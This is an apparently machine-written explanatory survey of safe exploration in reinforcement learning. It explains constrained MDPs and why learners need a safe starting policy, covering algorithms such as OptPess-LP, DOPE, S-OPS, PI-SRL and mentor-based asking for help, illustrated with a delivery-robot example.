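# Where a safe starting policy for reinforcement learning comes from

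## Exploration, safety and the policy a learner starts with

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns how to act from the results of its own actions. The program tries something, receives a numerical score for the outcome, and over many attempts comes to prefer the actions that scored well, without being told which action is correct. Researchers have used the technique to build programs that play Go at a superhuman level and control complex robots, mostly using simulators in which a failed attempt harms nobody. On a real street or in a real power grid, some failed attempts cause harm. *Safe exploration* means trying actions to learn from them while respecting a safety limit throughout.

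Many methods for safe exploration start with a policy (a rule for choosing actions) that respects the safety limit before any learning begins. Researchers have written much more about how to improve such a policy safely than about how to get one.

### Learning a delivery route by trial and error

A robot that carries parcels along a town's pavements might have to learn a route from a depot to a customer's door without hitting people. At each moment the robot is in some *state*, which includes its position, speed and whatever its sensors register about the people nearby. It takes an *action*, such as braking or steering left. The action affects the next state, but so does chance, because pedestrians move too. The robot then receives a *reward*, a number its designers have defined in advance, perhaps 100 points for reaching the door and minus one point for every second on the way. The robot's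 *policy* gives the action to take in each state, or the probability of each action. One delivery attempt is an *episode*, and a *reset* puts the robot back at the depot before the next one.

The robot's objective is to maximize the *return*, the total reward over an episode. Researchers often shrink later rewards using a discount factor γ between zero and one, multiplying a reward t steps ahead by γ^t. Barto explains in *Reinforcement Learning* that only the next reward matters when γ is zero, while rewards much further ahead also matter when γ is close to one. If every attempt ends after a finite number of steps, as a delivery does, γ can be one.

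The robot starts with no information about which actions lead to the door. A common remedy is to have it usually take the action that looks best so far and occasionally take a random one. It might never find the short cut through the park without these random actions, but sooner or later one will steer it towards a person, because they are chosen without regard to what is in the way.

### Keeping the cost apart from the reward

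Ray, Achiam and Amodei, in *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, give two reasons not to rely on subtracting points for collisions. First, designers cannot check beforehand which penalty corresponds to the level of safety they want. If the penalty is too small, the robot learns to clip pedestrians when doing so saves time, and if it is too large, the robot may learn only to stay in the depot. Second, a penalty that eventually produces a safe robot does not ensure that the robot is safe during training.

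They recommend a separate *cost* signal, with a limit on how much cost the robot may run up. The standard mathematical form is the *constrained Markov decision process*, or CMDP. Yang, Simão and colleagues (2023), in *Reinforcement Learning by Guided Safe Exploration*, write the learner's problem as

$$\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^{t} r_t\Big]\quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^{t} c_t\Big]\le d .$$

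Here π is the policy, r and c are the reward and cost at step t, and E is the average over all the ways an episode might go when the robot follows π. The number d is the *safety budget*, the largest expected total cost per episode that counts as safe. People, not the algorithm, choose it. In the simplest case, c is one whenever something unsafe happens and zero otherwise. A policy is safe if its expected total cost is within the budget, and the learner's task is to find the safe policy with the highest expected return. Running a policy whose expected total cost exceeds the budget is a *violation*. A single collision is an *unsafe event*, and even a safe policy can produce unsafe events.

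All of this assumes that the cost signal measures the right things. KYMA's *Arizona woman sues food delivery robot company for injuries* (2026) reports that a parking attendant has sued the maker of a delivery robot that she alleges knocked her to the ground in 2023. A sensor that detects contact with people would pick up such an accident. Daily Baltic's *Delivery robot collision injures up to nine bus passengers* (2026) describes a 
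case in Tallinn where up to nine passengers were injured when their driver braked sharply for a delivery robot that had entered a crossing against a red light. A cost signal based on contact with pedestrians would have stayed at zero despite these injuries. Ray and colleagues acknowledge the objection that constraints may only move the problem of specifying good behaviour from the reward to the cost. They reply that people can help to define costs just as they help to define rewards, and that a rule against striking humans stays relevant whatever the robot's task is.

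### Safe on average and safe at every step

Since the CMDP limits an expected total, "safe" in this literature usually means safe on average over an episode. Suppose that each contact with a person counts as one and the limit is an average of 0.01 per delivery. A robot that touches one person in every hundred deliveries exactly meets the limit. So does a robot that touches no one in 999 deliveries and runs into ten people in the next. Both satisfy the constraint equally well, though most people would not regard them as equally safe.

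*Reinforcement Learning with Almost Sure Constraints* (2021) gives a small example of how widely damage can vary between episodes when only its average is limited. An agent can go left, which earns one unit of reward and does one unit of damage, or go right, which ends the episode. If expected damage is limited to c, the best policy goes left with probability c/(1+c) each time, which is 5/6 for a limit of five. The average damage is then five, but about one episode in three ends with more than five units of damage and about one in seven with more than ten. If the limit of five must hold in every episode, the best policy goes left exactly five times and then goes right.

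Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024), in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, compare seven ways of writing the limit. The strictest must hold at every step with probability one. Such a limit might forbid the delivery robot from ever passing within half a metre of a person at more than walking pace, and the threshold could change along the route, as speed limits do. Researchers have favoured stepwise limits for planetary exploration and medical treatment, where one bad step can end the mission or kill the patient.

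A cap on the probability that anything unsafe happens during the episode falls between the average and the stepwise limit. Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues (2026) point out in *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* that many requirements in robotics naturally take this form, and that it is not equivalent to a limit on expected cost. The probability of at least one unsafe step never exceeds the expected number of unsafe steps, so a robot that averages at most 0.01 unsafe steps per delivery has at most a one per cent chance of any. But a low probability does not guarantee a low average. A robot that hits ten people in one of every thousand deliveries has only a 0.1 per cent chance of hitting anyone on a given trip, yet its average of 0.01 hits per delivery is already at the limit.

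The averaged limit is popular largely because it is convenient. Wachi and colleagues note that total cost has the same mathematical structure as total reward, so the same tools can estimate both. *Lagrangian* methods use this by subtracting a multiple of the cost from the reward, raising the multiple while the cost is over budget and lowering it when the cost falls below. The averaged limit can also be made as strict as desired. If costs are never negative and the budget is zero, a safe policy must avoid unsafe events with probability one. But in a town full of people, there may be no useful policy that meets a budget of zero.

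### Safe after training and safe during training

A learner changes its policy as it gains experience, so a safety limit can apply to only the final policy or to every policy it runs along the way. A delivery company that trains its robot in a simulator needs only the final policy to be safe, but if the robot learns in the street, the earlier policies must be safe too. Wendl, As and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors*, write this stronger requirement as an expected cost of at most d in each of the episodes 1 to N. They consider poor performance acceptable during learning, but not a lapse in safety.

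OpenAI's *Safety Gym* (2019) measured this distinction in simulated tasks where robots must reach goals, press buttons or push boxes while avoiding hazards. Ray and colleagues tested several algorithms on eighteen of these tasks. They recorded how far the final policy exceeded its safety cost budget and the average cost per step over the whole of training. They scaled both numbers so that PPO, a standard algorithm that ignores costs, scored one. With a Lagrangian penalty added, PPO's final excess was only 0.026, close to full compliance, while its cost over training was 0.245, about a quarter of the unconstrained robot's. The two figures are not directly comparable because part of the training cost was within the budget, but an evaluation of only the finished policy would have missed most of the harm done during training.

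Another algorithm in the comparison, constrained policy optimization (CPO), tries to enforce the limit at every update. It did worse on both measures, with 0.593 for the final excess and 0.646 for the cost during training, which surprised Ray and colleagues. Newer algorithms have followed, some with proofs, but in November 2026 Mestres and colleagues still described CPO and its best-known relatives as generally unable to guarantee that the limit holds throughout learning.

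A learner that starts from nothing has a more basic problem than the choice of algorithm. Before its first collision, the delivery robot has no data that distinguish steering past a lamp-post from steering into a pedestrian, because the cost signal arrives only after the event. *Safe Exploration of State and Action Spaces in Reinforcement Learning* (García and Fernández, 2014) makes the general point that random exploration has to visit a harmful state before it can label that state as harmful. The paper gives the example of a hovering helicopter, which random control inputs may crash repeatedly.

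A neural network usually needs many examples before it can reliably recognise a danger. According to *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018), a standard deep reinforcement learner of that period made on the order of a million catastrophic mistakes during training, such as jumping off a cliff. The review also describes a 2017 remedy that relies on a person's knowledge of danger, which the learner lacks. The person labels dangerous actions, and a second network trained on those labels blocks similar ones. This prevented every catastrophe in simple settings and a significant fraction in more complex ones.

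Yang and colleagues saw the same early failures with algorithms that do account for a safety limit. They ran CPO and a Lagrangian method from scratch on three simulated navigation tasks. In the two simpler tasks, both algorithms broke the limit at first but later found safe policies. In the hardest task, where the hazards moved before every episode, neither algorithm became safe.

An untrained learner is safe from the first episode if random behaviour stays within the budget, for example because the robot is slow and light or the car park is empty. The random policy is then a safe starting policy, but somebody still has to know that before switching the robot on.

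### Where the first safe policy comes from

A *safe starting policy*, also called a baseline, initial or prior policy, is one known to respect the safety limit before learning begins. It need not be good at the task. A delivery robot could start with a policy of moving very slowly and stopping whenever anyone comes near, as long as that policy stays within the safety limit in expectation. The learner can then explore by making small changes to this policy, or return control to it when a new action looks too risky. Theorems about such methods tend to depend on the starting policy. For example, Mestres and colleagues prove that their algorithm keeps any excess over the limit small throughout training if the first policy is safe. If the first policy is unsafe, they show only that the excess shrinks over time.

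Researchers have long assumed that a safe starting policy is available. In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), an influential research agenda, Dario Amodei and colleagues proposed limiting exploration to actions from which a trusted policy could recover, provided that one was available. García and Fernández also required a predefined safe baseline. In a 2023 review, Yang and colleagues objected that such approaches "largely neglect how this policy is computed or what makes it effective". That objection applies somewhat less now. Wendl and colleagues still assume a safe prior policy in their proof, but they also obtain such policies in practice, from recorded data and from simulators, and test what happens when learning starts from them.

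Designers can handle the safety of a starting policy in broadly four ways. First, if a human operator or an older controller already does the job acceptably, they can keep it, copy it or learn from its records. Second, if they have a good enough model of the dangers, they can calculate in advance which actions are safe. Third, they can train the policy in a laboratory, meaning any controlled environment with resets, such as a simulator, a fenced yard or an isolated software environment. In a fenced yard, for example, a robot can hit test dummies as often as it needs to while learning. Fourth, they can do without a safe starting policy and either rely on another safeguard or accept safety violations early on.

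The laboratory answer is attractive because nobody needs to have already solved the task or written down how the dangers work. It is open to dispute on two points. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* suggests the less obvious one when it describes simulated exploration as reducing, rather than removing, the opportunity for catastrophe.

Safety learned in a sandbox may not carry over to the real world. Dummies do not step back suddenly or chase a ball across the pavement, so a robot that has learned to avoid them may have learned something slightly different from avoiding people. Ray and colleagues expected this kind of interaction with humans to be so hard to simulate that training would have to move into the real world. Safety may also not last once the robot resumes learning. *Absolutist AI* (2023), which raises both objections to sandbox training, notes that a system that keeps exploring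 after deployment will perform some actions that are not the best available, and that some of those could be catastrophic. A perfect simulator would resolve the first objection but not the second, because every update replaces the tested policy with an untested one.

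## Whether learning needs a safe policy at the start

A problem with only two actions shows why a learner may need outside information about danger. Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025) call it "Heaven or Hell" in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*. Each action takes the agent to a state it can never leave, one with a high reward on every later step and the other with a low reward. Nothing the agent sees beforehand distinguishes the two actions, so it can only guess, and any rule for guessing that does well in one version of the problem does badly when the actions are swapped.

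Researchers measure such failures by *regret*, the total reward a learner loses while learning, compared with a reference policy, usually the best one that respects the safety limit. Regret is *sublinear* if the average loss per episode shrinks towards zero as learning continues. For example, if regret equals the square root of the number of episodes, it is 100 after 10,000 episodes and 1,000 after a million, so the average loss falls from 0.01 to 0.001. With *linear* regret, the average loss per episode stays about the same however long the learner runs. If Heaven gives a reward of one unit per step and Hell gives none, an agent that picks at random loses half a unit per step on average, forever.

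A reset after each attempt would solve this problem, because the agent could visit both states and then keep choosing Heaven. Relying on resets means assuming that errors are recoverable. But resets are not enough when every attempt has to respect a safety limit.

### Why resets are not enough

*Safe Learning in Tree-Form Sequential Decision Making* (Bernasconi, Cacciamani and colleagues, 2022) studies an agent that faces the same tree of choices and chance events in every round. The paper proves that, in general, any algorithm that keeps expected cost below a threshold in every round with high probability has linear regret. *Learning Adversarial MDPs with Stochastic Hard Constraints* (Stradi, Marchesi and colleagues, 2025) notes that this holds even for *bandits*, problems in which each episode consists of one choice from a fixed list of actions.

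Suppose a delivery robot picks one of two routes each morning. Each route has an expected cost between zero and one, and the robot's safety budget is 0.3. In one town the northern route costs zero and the southern route costs one, and in another town the costs are reversed. The robot does not know which town it is in. Whatever probabilities it gives to the two routes on the first morning, its expected cost is at least 0.5 in one of the towns, so it exceeds the budget there before collecting any data.

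Telling the robot about one safe route may not help. Suppose it knows that the northern route costs exactly 0.3, which is its whole budget, and knows nothing about the southern route, which might cost as much as 1. If it takes the southern route with probability p, its expected cost could be as high as 0.3 + 0.7p, which is over budget for any p above zero. So the robot can never try the southern route, and if that route is in fact safer and faster, the robot loses the same amount of reward every morning.

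If the northern route costs only 0.1, the robot's expected cost is at most 0.1 + 0.9p, so it can take the southern route on up to two mornings in nine without risking a violation. The *slack*, which is the budget minus the cost of the known safe policy, is 0.2 here. Bernasconi and colleagues show that regret over T rounds grows in proportion to T when the slack is zero, and in proportion to √T divided by the slack when it is positive. A learner therefore needs a starting policy that is safer than the limit requires.

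### What a known safe policy makes possible

*Learning Policies with Zero or Bounded Constraint Violation for Constrained MDPs* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) extended this idea from single choices to sequences of decisions. Its algorithm, OptPess-LP, learns over K episodes of H steps each, in an environment with a finite number of states |S| and actions |A|. Reward and cost at each step lie between zero and one. The learner starts with no information about rewards, costs or transition probabilities, but it has a policy π₀ whose expected cost per episode, c₀, is strictly below the safety budget d.

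The algorithm combines optimism about reward with *pessimism* about cost, which means adding a margin for uncertainty to estimated costs so that poorly known actions count as dangerous. Before each episode it goes through the following steps:

1. It estimates the reward, cost and transition probabilities of each action in each state from all earlier episodes.
2. It adds a margin to each estimated cost. The margin is proportional to 1/√N, where N is the number of times the learner has tried that action in that state at that step of an episode.
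3. It uses these padded costs to estimate the total cost of π₀. If the result is at or above the midpoint between c₀ and d, it runs π₀ for another episode.
4. If the result is below the midpoint, it considers every policy whose padded cost is at most d. It runs the one with the highest estimated reward, after adding a bonus for actions it has rarely tried.

In the early episodes, the margins are so large that even π₀ looks unsafe on the learner's own estimates. The algorithm runs it anyway because π₀ was supplied as a safe policy. Running π₀ repeatedly shrinks the margins along the paths it takes. Once π₀'s padded cost falls below the midpoint, policies close enough to π₀ also pass the test, and the learner can start using them.

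Suppose the cost counts the steps the delivery robot spends within half a metre of a pedestrian, and the budget is 4 per delivery. If the starting policy has an expected cost of 2, the slack is 2 and the switching point is 3. The robot repeats its starting policy until the padded estimate falls below 3. With an expected cost of 3.5, the slack would be 0.5 and the switching point would be 3.75.

Liu and colleagues prove that, with a probability that the designer can set as close to one as desired, no policy the algorithm runs in any of the K episodes has an expected cost above the budget. The leading term in the bound on its regret is

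$$\frac{H^3}{d-c_0}\sqrt{|S|^3\,|A|\,K}$$

up to constants and logarithms. Changing the starting cost from 2 to 3.5 divides the slack by four and so makes this term four times larger. Earlier algorithms that began without a safe policy also had regret of order √K, but their total violation could grow at the same rate. A safe starting policy removes the violations at the price of a larger constant in the regret.

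The slack appears in the denominator because of a comparison in the proof. The best safe policy may use the whole budget, so its padded cost is over the limit and the algorithm cannot choose it yet. The proof replaces it with a mixture that follows the best policy on some episodes and π₀ on the others. Suppose the limit is 4 and the best policy has a padded cost of 5. If π₀ has just reached a padded cost of 3, the mixture can use the best policy on half of the episodes, since the average of 3 and 5 is 4. If π₀ starts with a cost of 3.5, its padded cost at the switching point is 3.75, and the share falls to a fifth. With less slack, the learner has to stay closer to its starting policy while it is still uncertain.

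### How long the learner stays with its starting policy

The theorem allows the first phase to be extremely long. Suppose a toy problem has 20 steps, ten states and four actions, with a planned run of a billion episodes and an allowed failure probability of 5 per cent. Suppose also that π₀ passes through the same states and takes the same actions in every episode, which is the easiest case because data about its path accumulate fastest. With a budget of 4 and a starting cost of 2, the total margin has to fall below one before the learner can switch, which takes about 570 million episodes by the algorithm's formula. With a starting cost of 3.5, the margin has to fall below 0.25. Because the margin shrinks with the square root of the number of visits, this takes 16 times as long, or about nine billion episodes, so the planned run would end before the learner had tried anything new.

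Bura, HasanzadeZonuzy and colleagues (*DOPE*, 2021) encountered this problem when they implemented OptPess-LP, for which Liu and colleagues had reported no experiments. They called its performance "singularly bad". The algorithm kept returning to the starting policy for long stretches, and its regret grew linearly for a large number of samples.

Their own algorithm, DOPE, adds a second kind of optimism. Many sets of transition probabilities usually fit the data collected so far, and DOPE plans with the set that gives the best predicted result, while still padding the costs. This gives the learner more reason to explore without loosening the safety limit. In their simulations, DOPE clearly outperformed the earlier methods. Its regret bound is also smaller than OptPess-LP's by a factor of √|S|, which is ten for a problem with 100 states.

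Like OptPess-LP, DOPE needs a safe baseline policy at the start, along with that policy's expected cost, which must be strictly below the budget. Liu and colleagues show in an appendix that OptPess-LP can do without the exact cost. Bura and colleagues consider the baseline policy necessary because they require the constraint to hold in every episode. They describe it as an inexpert policy that cannot explore the whole environment on its own.

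Stradi and colleagues' algorithm, S-OPS, explores from the first episode. Before each episode, it chooses at random between the known safe policy and a new one. It sets the probabilities so that the expected cost stays within the budget even if the new policy is as costly as the data allow. At the start there are no data, so the algorithm assumes that the new policy incurs the maximum cost at every step. If an episode has 20 steps that cost at most 1 each, the budget is 4 and the safe policy costs 2, the new policy can run with probability one in nine, since 20/9 + 2 × 8/9 = 4. If the safe policy costs 3.5, the probability drops to about 3 per cent.

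This works only because the limit applies to an average that includes the coin toss. The robot may be running an untested policy on one delivery in nine, and that delivery could use five times the budget. The guarantee does not cover limits that must hold on every delivery or every step.

### Limits on what a safe start can do

Better algorithms can shorten the cautious phase, but they cannot remove the dependence on slack. Stradi and colleagues prove that if an algorithm's total violation grows more slowly than √T, there are problems in which its regret is at least of order √T divided by the largest slack any policy achieves. This holds however the algorithm explores, and whether it starts with a safe policy or has to find one.

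The starting policy's reward matters too, because the learner loses more by being cautious when that policy is worse at the task. *Data-Dependent Regret Bounds for Constrained MABs* (2025) gives a bandit algorithm whose regret bound includes a term for the difference in performance between the known safe decision and the best safe one. If that difference is g in each of T rounds, the term is about g√T, so a safe decision that loses 0.1 per round adds a fifth as much to the bound as one that loses 0.5. The paper also proves a lower bound showing that this term reflects the difficulty of the problem itself.

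Even a safe start may not be enough when the safety limit is stricter. In *Online Learning with Unknown Constraints*, Sridharan and Yoo (2024) require every action to be safe, so the learner cannot offset a risky action with safe ones at other times. They observe that learning is then impossible without an initial set of actions known to be safe. Their algorithm keeps a list of all the safety rules consistent with its observations so far and takes only actions that are safe under every rule on the list. Each observation can eliminate some rules and so add actions to the safe set.

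A useful starting policy has to be informative as well as safe, because whether the safe set grows depends on what the safe actions reveal. If cost is a linear function of the action, measuring the cost of gentle steering also provides information about sharper steering, and Sridharan and Yoo obtain regret of order √T. But if a robot's only known safe action is waiting in the depot, it may wait there for years without learning anything about crossing a road. Sridharan and Yoo define a quantity that measures the conflict between earning reward and gaining information about safety, and prove that if it stays large on average, no safe algorithm can bring its average regret down to zero.

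### Starting without a known safe policy

A designer can avoid the need for a safe starting policy by accepting some violations. Liu and colleagues propose a second algorithm, OptPess-PrimalDual, which requires only that a strictly safe policy exists and that its expected cost is known, not the policy itself. The algorithm is a Lagrangian method that adjusts its penalty for cost as it learns.

A standard algorithm of this kind would accumulate violations of order √K as its estimation errors add up. OptPess-PrimalDual counteracts this by using a budget slightly below the real one. The difference shrinks roughly as 1/√k, where k is the current episode. Over K episodes, these reductions also add up to order √K, and Liu and colleagues size them to cancel the growing part of the error. The total violation then stays below a constant, however long the learner runs, and regret is still of order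 √K.

The constant may be large. It depends on a number of early episodes of order

$$\frac{H^4\,|S|^3\,|A|}{(d-c_0)^2}$$

again leaving out constants and logarithms. For the toy problem above with a slack of 2, this expression comes to 160 million. Such worst-case bounds are often far too pessimistic about a particular problem, but a guarantee of "bounded violation" on its own does not say much about how a robot will behave in its first month.

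The definition of total violation is also generous. Liu and colleagues add up expected cost minus budget over all episodes and count a negative total as zero. Suppose the budget is 4, and the robot runs one episode with an expected cost of 10 and then six with an expected cost of 3. The first episode is 6 over budget and the other six are each 1 under, so the recorded violation is zero. Stradi and colleagues object to this kind of accounting because avoiding a collision does not repair an earlier crash.

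An algorithm called CV-OPS obtains a constant total even when only the episodes that go over budget are counted. It begins with a search that runs two learning procedures against each other. One proposes policies that reduce the violation, and the other puts more weight on whichever constraint the policies violate most. The search stops when the recorded costs show that the policies tried so far are, on average, within every limit by a clear margin. A random choice among those policies then becomes the safe starting policy, which S-OPS uses for the rest of the run.

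CV-OPS still uses a safe starting policy, which it obtains through a period of unsafe learning. The bound on the length of this period is inversely proportional to the fourth power of the largest available slack, so halving the slack makes the bound 16 times larger. Stradi and colleagues note that a better search procedure would reduce the fourth power to a square. Whether the approach is acceptable depends mainly on how bad an early violation can be. A company might accept a few weeks of excessive braking from its robot, but not of collisions. The proofs assume that each episode starts afresh, so they do not apply to damage that carries over into the next one.

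### Asking for help instead

Plaut and colleagues consider an agent that starts with no knowledge of its environment and is never reset. At each step it can ask a *mentor*, such as a human supervisor, to show what they would do in the current state. The agent should eventually perform almost as well as the mentor while asking less and less often.

Access to a mentor does not by itself keep an agent safe. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) proved in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* that, in general, an agent either keeps asking for help at a constant rate or is almost certain to cause a catastrophe, defined as any irreparable harm. This holds even if the mentor can avoid catastrophe with certainty. The agent cannot safely stop asking unless it can predict what the mentor would do in states it has not asked about.

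Two assumptions make such predictions possible. The first is that the mentor's policy belongs to a known class of policies that is simple enough to learn in an ordinary prediction problem without catastrophes. The second is what Plaut and colleagues call *local generalization*. It means that an action the mentor recommends in one state is almost as good in a similar state. In symbols, let μ(s, a) be the probability of avoiding catastrophe when the agent takes action a in state s, and let m(s) be the mentor's action in that state. Then for any two states s and s′,

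$$\big|\mu(s,m(s))-\mu(s,m(s'))\big|\le L\,\lVert s-s'\rVert .$$

The right-hand side is a constant L times the distance between the states. If the mentor has told the robot to brake for a child three metres away, then braking for a child 3.1 metres away should be nearly as safe as what the mentor would choose there.

Whether the assumption holds depends on how the designer describes the states. Plaut and colleagues give the example of spots on an X-ray. If the risk of cancer jumped as soon as a spot exceeded three millimetres, a description that recorded only size would put a harmless spot and a dangerous one close together, while a better description would put them far apart. The agent does not have to know L or construct such a description itself, but it needs an accurate measure of how far the current state is from those it has already asked about.

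At each step, the agent works out what it would do on its own. It looks for the earlier state closest to its current one in which the mentor chose that action. If that state is further away than some threshold, the agent asks the mentor and copies the mentor's action. Otherwise it usually acts alone, though it occasionally asks at random to improve its predictions. A low threshold makes the agent safer but more dependent on the mentor.

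Plaut and colleagues compare the agent's total reward with what the mentor would have earned from the same starting point. If the agent goes to Hell when its mentor would have gone to Heaven, its shortfall grows with every step it spends there. Some earlier work used a less strict measure, which compared the two only in the states the agent reached. An agent in Hell does perfectly well by that measure, since nobody could do any better there.

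Plaut and colleagues prove that both the regret and the number of questions are sublinear in T, the planned number of steps. One catastrophe can forfeit all later reward, so an average error rate that falls towards zero is not enough. They first show that the agent's total risk of catastrophe beyond the mentor's goes to zero as T increases, and then that the regret is at most about T times the bound on that additional risk. They believe this is the first proof that an agent can earn high reward and become self-sufficient in an unknown, unbounded environment with no resets, where mistakes may be irreversible.

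### The cost of many dimensions

The guarantee weakens quickly as states become more complicated. If it takes n numbers to describe a state, the bounds on regret and on questions both grow as

$$T^{\frac{2n+1}{2n+2}} .$$

The exponent is always less than one, so both quantities are sublinear. But the exponent approaches one as n grows, because the agent has to ask about enough states to have a similar one nearby wherever it goes. Covering a line at intervals of a tenth of its length takes about ten points, while covering a ten-dimensional cube at the same spacing takes about ten billion.

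The table shows what the formula implies if all constants and logarithms are left out.

| Numbers describing a state | Exponent | Bound per step when T is one million | Value of T at which the bound is 1% per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3/4 | 3% | 10⁸ |
| 2 | 5/6 | 10% | 10¹² |
| 10 | 21/22 | 53% | 10⁴⁴ |

A delivery robot would need far more than ten numbers to describe a busy pavement. The figures in the table are upper bounds, and an agent whose experiences are concentrated in a small part of the space might do much better. But some of the asking is built into the algorithm, which asks at random on each step with the probability shown in the third column. With ten numbers and a million planned steps, the agent would still be asking on about half of its steps at the end.

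Plaut and colleagues say that their algorithm is not ready for practical use. Its rates are slow, and it needs a lot of computation and complete information about the current state. It also needs a perfect measure of distance, which they compare to a perfect detector of unfamiliar situations. Building such a detector remains a major open problem.

### Laboratory training or a mentor

For high-stakes uses, Plaut and colleagues reject training agents "entirely in controlled lab settings where all errors are recoverable". They argue that a sufficiently general agent will inevitably meet new situations after deployment, and that models often behave unpredictably in such situations. However many mistakes an AI surgeon has made on simulated patients, some real patient will differ from all of them, so Plaut and colleagues would rather have a human surgeon ready to take over.

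This argument is stronger for more general agents. A robot that carries parcels along one fenced path will encounter few situations that its designers could not have included in training, whereas a robot surgeon or a self-driving car will encounter many. The argument also applies only to agents that rely entirely on laboratory training. An agent could learn its first policy in a simulator and still ask for help after deployment. It would have to recognise when a situation is unfamiliar, but so would the agent that Plaut and colleagues propose. A robot surgeon that fails to notice that a patient is unusual will not call a human surgeon, wherever it was trained.

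A mentor arguably does not remove the need for a safe policy, since the mentor supplies a policy one query at a time. At the start, when every state is unfamiliar, the agent asks about each one and copies the answer, so it is running the mentor's policy just as OptPess-LP runs π₀. The theorem guarantees only that the agent will be almost as good as the mentor, even if the mentor is reckless. The phrase "no prior knowledge" describes the agent at the start and leaves out what the mentor knows.

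Getting the policy from a mentor still has a practical advantage. A human driver can show what to do at a particular junction without being able to write down a rule for all junctions, and nobody has to decide in advance which junctions will matter. But the mentor has to be available whenever the agent asks, and has to answer before the agent acts. This is reasonable to expect of a surgeon who is already in the operating theatre, but harder to arrange when a car needs an answer within half a second, or when a company has thousands of robots and a handful of supervisors.

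Plaut and colleagues suggest collecting some of the answers beforehand and giving them to the agent as an initial dataset, so that it would no longer have to cover the whole state space with questions. They expect this could significantly improve their bounds, but leave the proof to future work.

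## Taking the policy from existing operation, demonstrations and logs

Most organisations that want to automate a job already have someone or something doing it. For example, couriers deliver parcels, an older control program runs a boiler, and last year's ranking model orders search results. In *Safe Exploration for Optimizing Contextual Bandits*, Jagerman, Markov and de Rijke (2020) consider it very reasonable to assume a safe baseline, because most industrial settings have a production system that can serve as one.

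An existing system also has an operating record, which a new policy lacks. The algorithm OptPess-LP needs both a safe policy and its expected cost, and an incident log can be used to estimate that cost. If a robot has made 3,000 deliveries without touching anyone, its owner can be 95 per cent confident that it touches someone on fewer than about one delivery in 1,000, provided that the deliveries were independent and future ones are similar. Showing a rate below one in 10,000 would take about 30,000 deliveries without contact. The estimate doesn't require a simulator or a theory of how pedestrians move.

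The simplest existing policy is to do nothing. A robot that stays in the depot hits nobody, so we know without data that its slack is the whole safety budget. But doing nothing is safe only when delay causes no harm, which rules it out for a robot halfway across a road. García and Fernández tested their method on four simulated tasks, and an agent that does nothing soon fails in two of them, balancing a pole on a moving cart and hovering a helicopter.

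### Replacing a production system only on evidence

Jagerman and colleagues' algorithm, SEA, trains a new policy on the production system's logs while that system keeps running. For each decision, the log holds the situation, the action, the reward and the system's probability of choosing that action. SEA uses these probabilities to estimate how well the new policy would have done. For example, if the old ranking model shows a list of results with probability 0.1 and the new one would show it with probability 0.5, each click on that list counts five times.

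SEA then calculates a confidence interval for each policy's average reward. It switches to the new policy only when the bottom of the new policy's interval is at least as high as the top of the old one's. Jagerman and colleagues prove that, at any given time, the chance of deploying a worse policy is at most 10 per cent with the settings they use. Because SEA repeats the comparison after every interaction, the chance of switching to a worse policy at least once over a long run could be higher.

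The method works only if the old system varies its behaviour, because a controller that always responds in the same way provides no evidence about the alternatives. If rewards lie between zero and one and the old system gives every action a probability of at least 0.1, one of the two terms in the interval's width falls to 0.01 after about 8,600 interactions. If the rarest action has a probability of 0.001, this takes about 860,000 interactions.

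"Safe" here means earning at least as much reward as the production system. That definition suits a search engine, where a bad ranking annoys people and their clicks reflect it. But a delivery robot could earn more reward by delivering faster while also hitting more people. Its owner would also have to run a similar test on collisions, and switch only when the upper end of the new policy's confidence interval for collisions is within the allowed limit.

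### Small changes to a safe but mediocre policy

García and Fernández's algorithm, PI-SRL, starts from a controller that is safe but far from optimal, such as a hand-written program. It first copies the controller as a list of *cases*, each a state and the action taken there. In each new state, the agent looks for the nearest case on the list. If that case is within a threshold distance, the state is *known* and the agent repeats the recorded action. Otherwise the state is *unknown*, so the controller chooses the action and the agent adds the state and action to the list. The threshold is the average distance between one state and the next when the controller is running, so a known state is within about one step of a recorded one.

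Simply recording the controller does not work as well. In an informal test, García and Fernández stored every state and action from 100 helicopter episodes, 600,000 cases in all, and the resulting copy crashed continuously. Each action was slightly wrong, and the errors added up until the helicopter reached states the controller had never visited, where even the nearest stored case was a poor guide. Imitating demonstrations generally has this problem. PI-SRL reduces it by letting the copy fly while cases are still being added, so that the controller can supply actions for the states that the copy's mistakes lead to. With fewer than 50,000 cases, this copy flew without crashing, though its average score was about 9 per cent worse than the controller's.

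The remedy requires a controller that can take over at any moment. A company that has only recordings of human drivers cannot find out how they would have handled a skid if none of them ever got into one.

Once the copy is ready, PI-SRL tries to improve it. In known states, the agent adds a small random change to the recorded action. The designer sets the typical size of these changes, σ. In unknown states, the controller takes over until the agent returns to a known state. PI-SRL learns only from episodes whose total reward is close to the best so far, and it replaces a recorded action only if the changed action led to a better result than expected. It also adds the unknown states from these episodes to the list, so the known region gradually shifts towards the states that better behaviour reaches.

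In a car-parking task, the original controller took the long way round an obstacle. With σ at 0.0009, the car never crashed but hardly improved. With σ at 0.09, it found a shorter route on the other side and earned the highest reward, but it crashed an average of 78.8 times in 500 attempts. Raising σ to 0.9 caused more crashes and reduced the reward.

The helicopter results were more encouraging. The controller's average score was about −78,000 per episode. With σ at 0.0009, PI-SRL averaged about −36,000 over 5,000 episodes without crashing. With σ ten times larger, it reached about −15,000 but sometimes crashed.

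Handing back control therefore reduces accidents but does not eliminate them. A random change can take the car from a known state straight into a wall, or into an unknown state from which the controller cannot recover. García and Fernández accept that some accidents are unavoidable during exploration. They recommend starting with a very small σ and raising it until the policy is good enough or there is too much damage, so a designer may find out that σ is too large only after the damage has happened.

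They also tried worse starting policies for the helicopter. PI-SRL still learned to fly nearly optimally from a policy that crashed occasionally, but with more crashes during learning. When the starting policy crashed in almost every episode, PI-SRL improved somewhat and then stopped improving.

### Changing only what the data support

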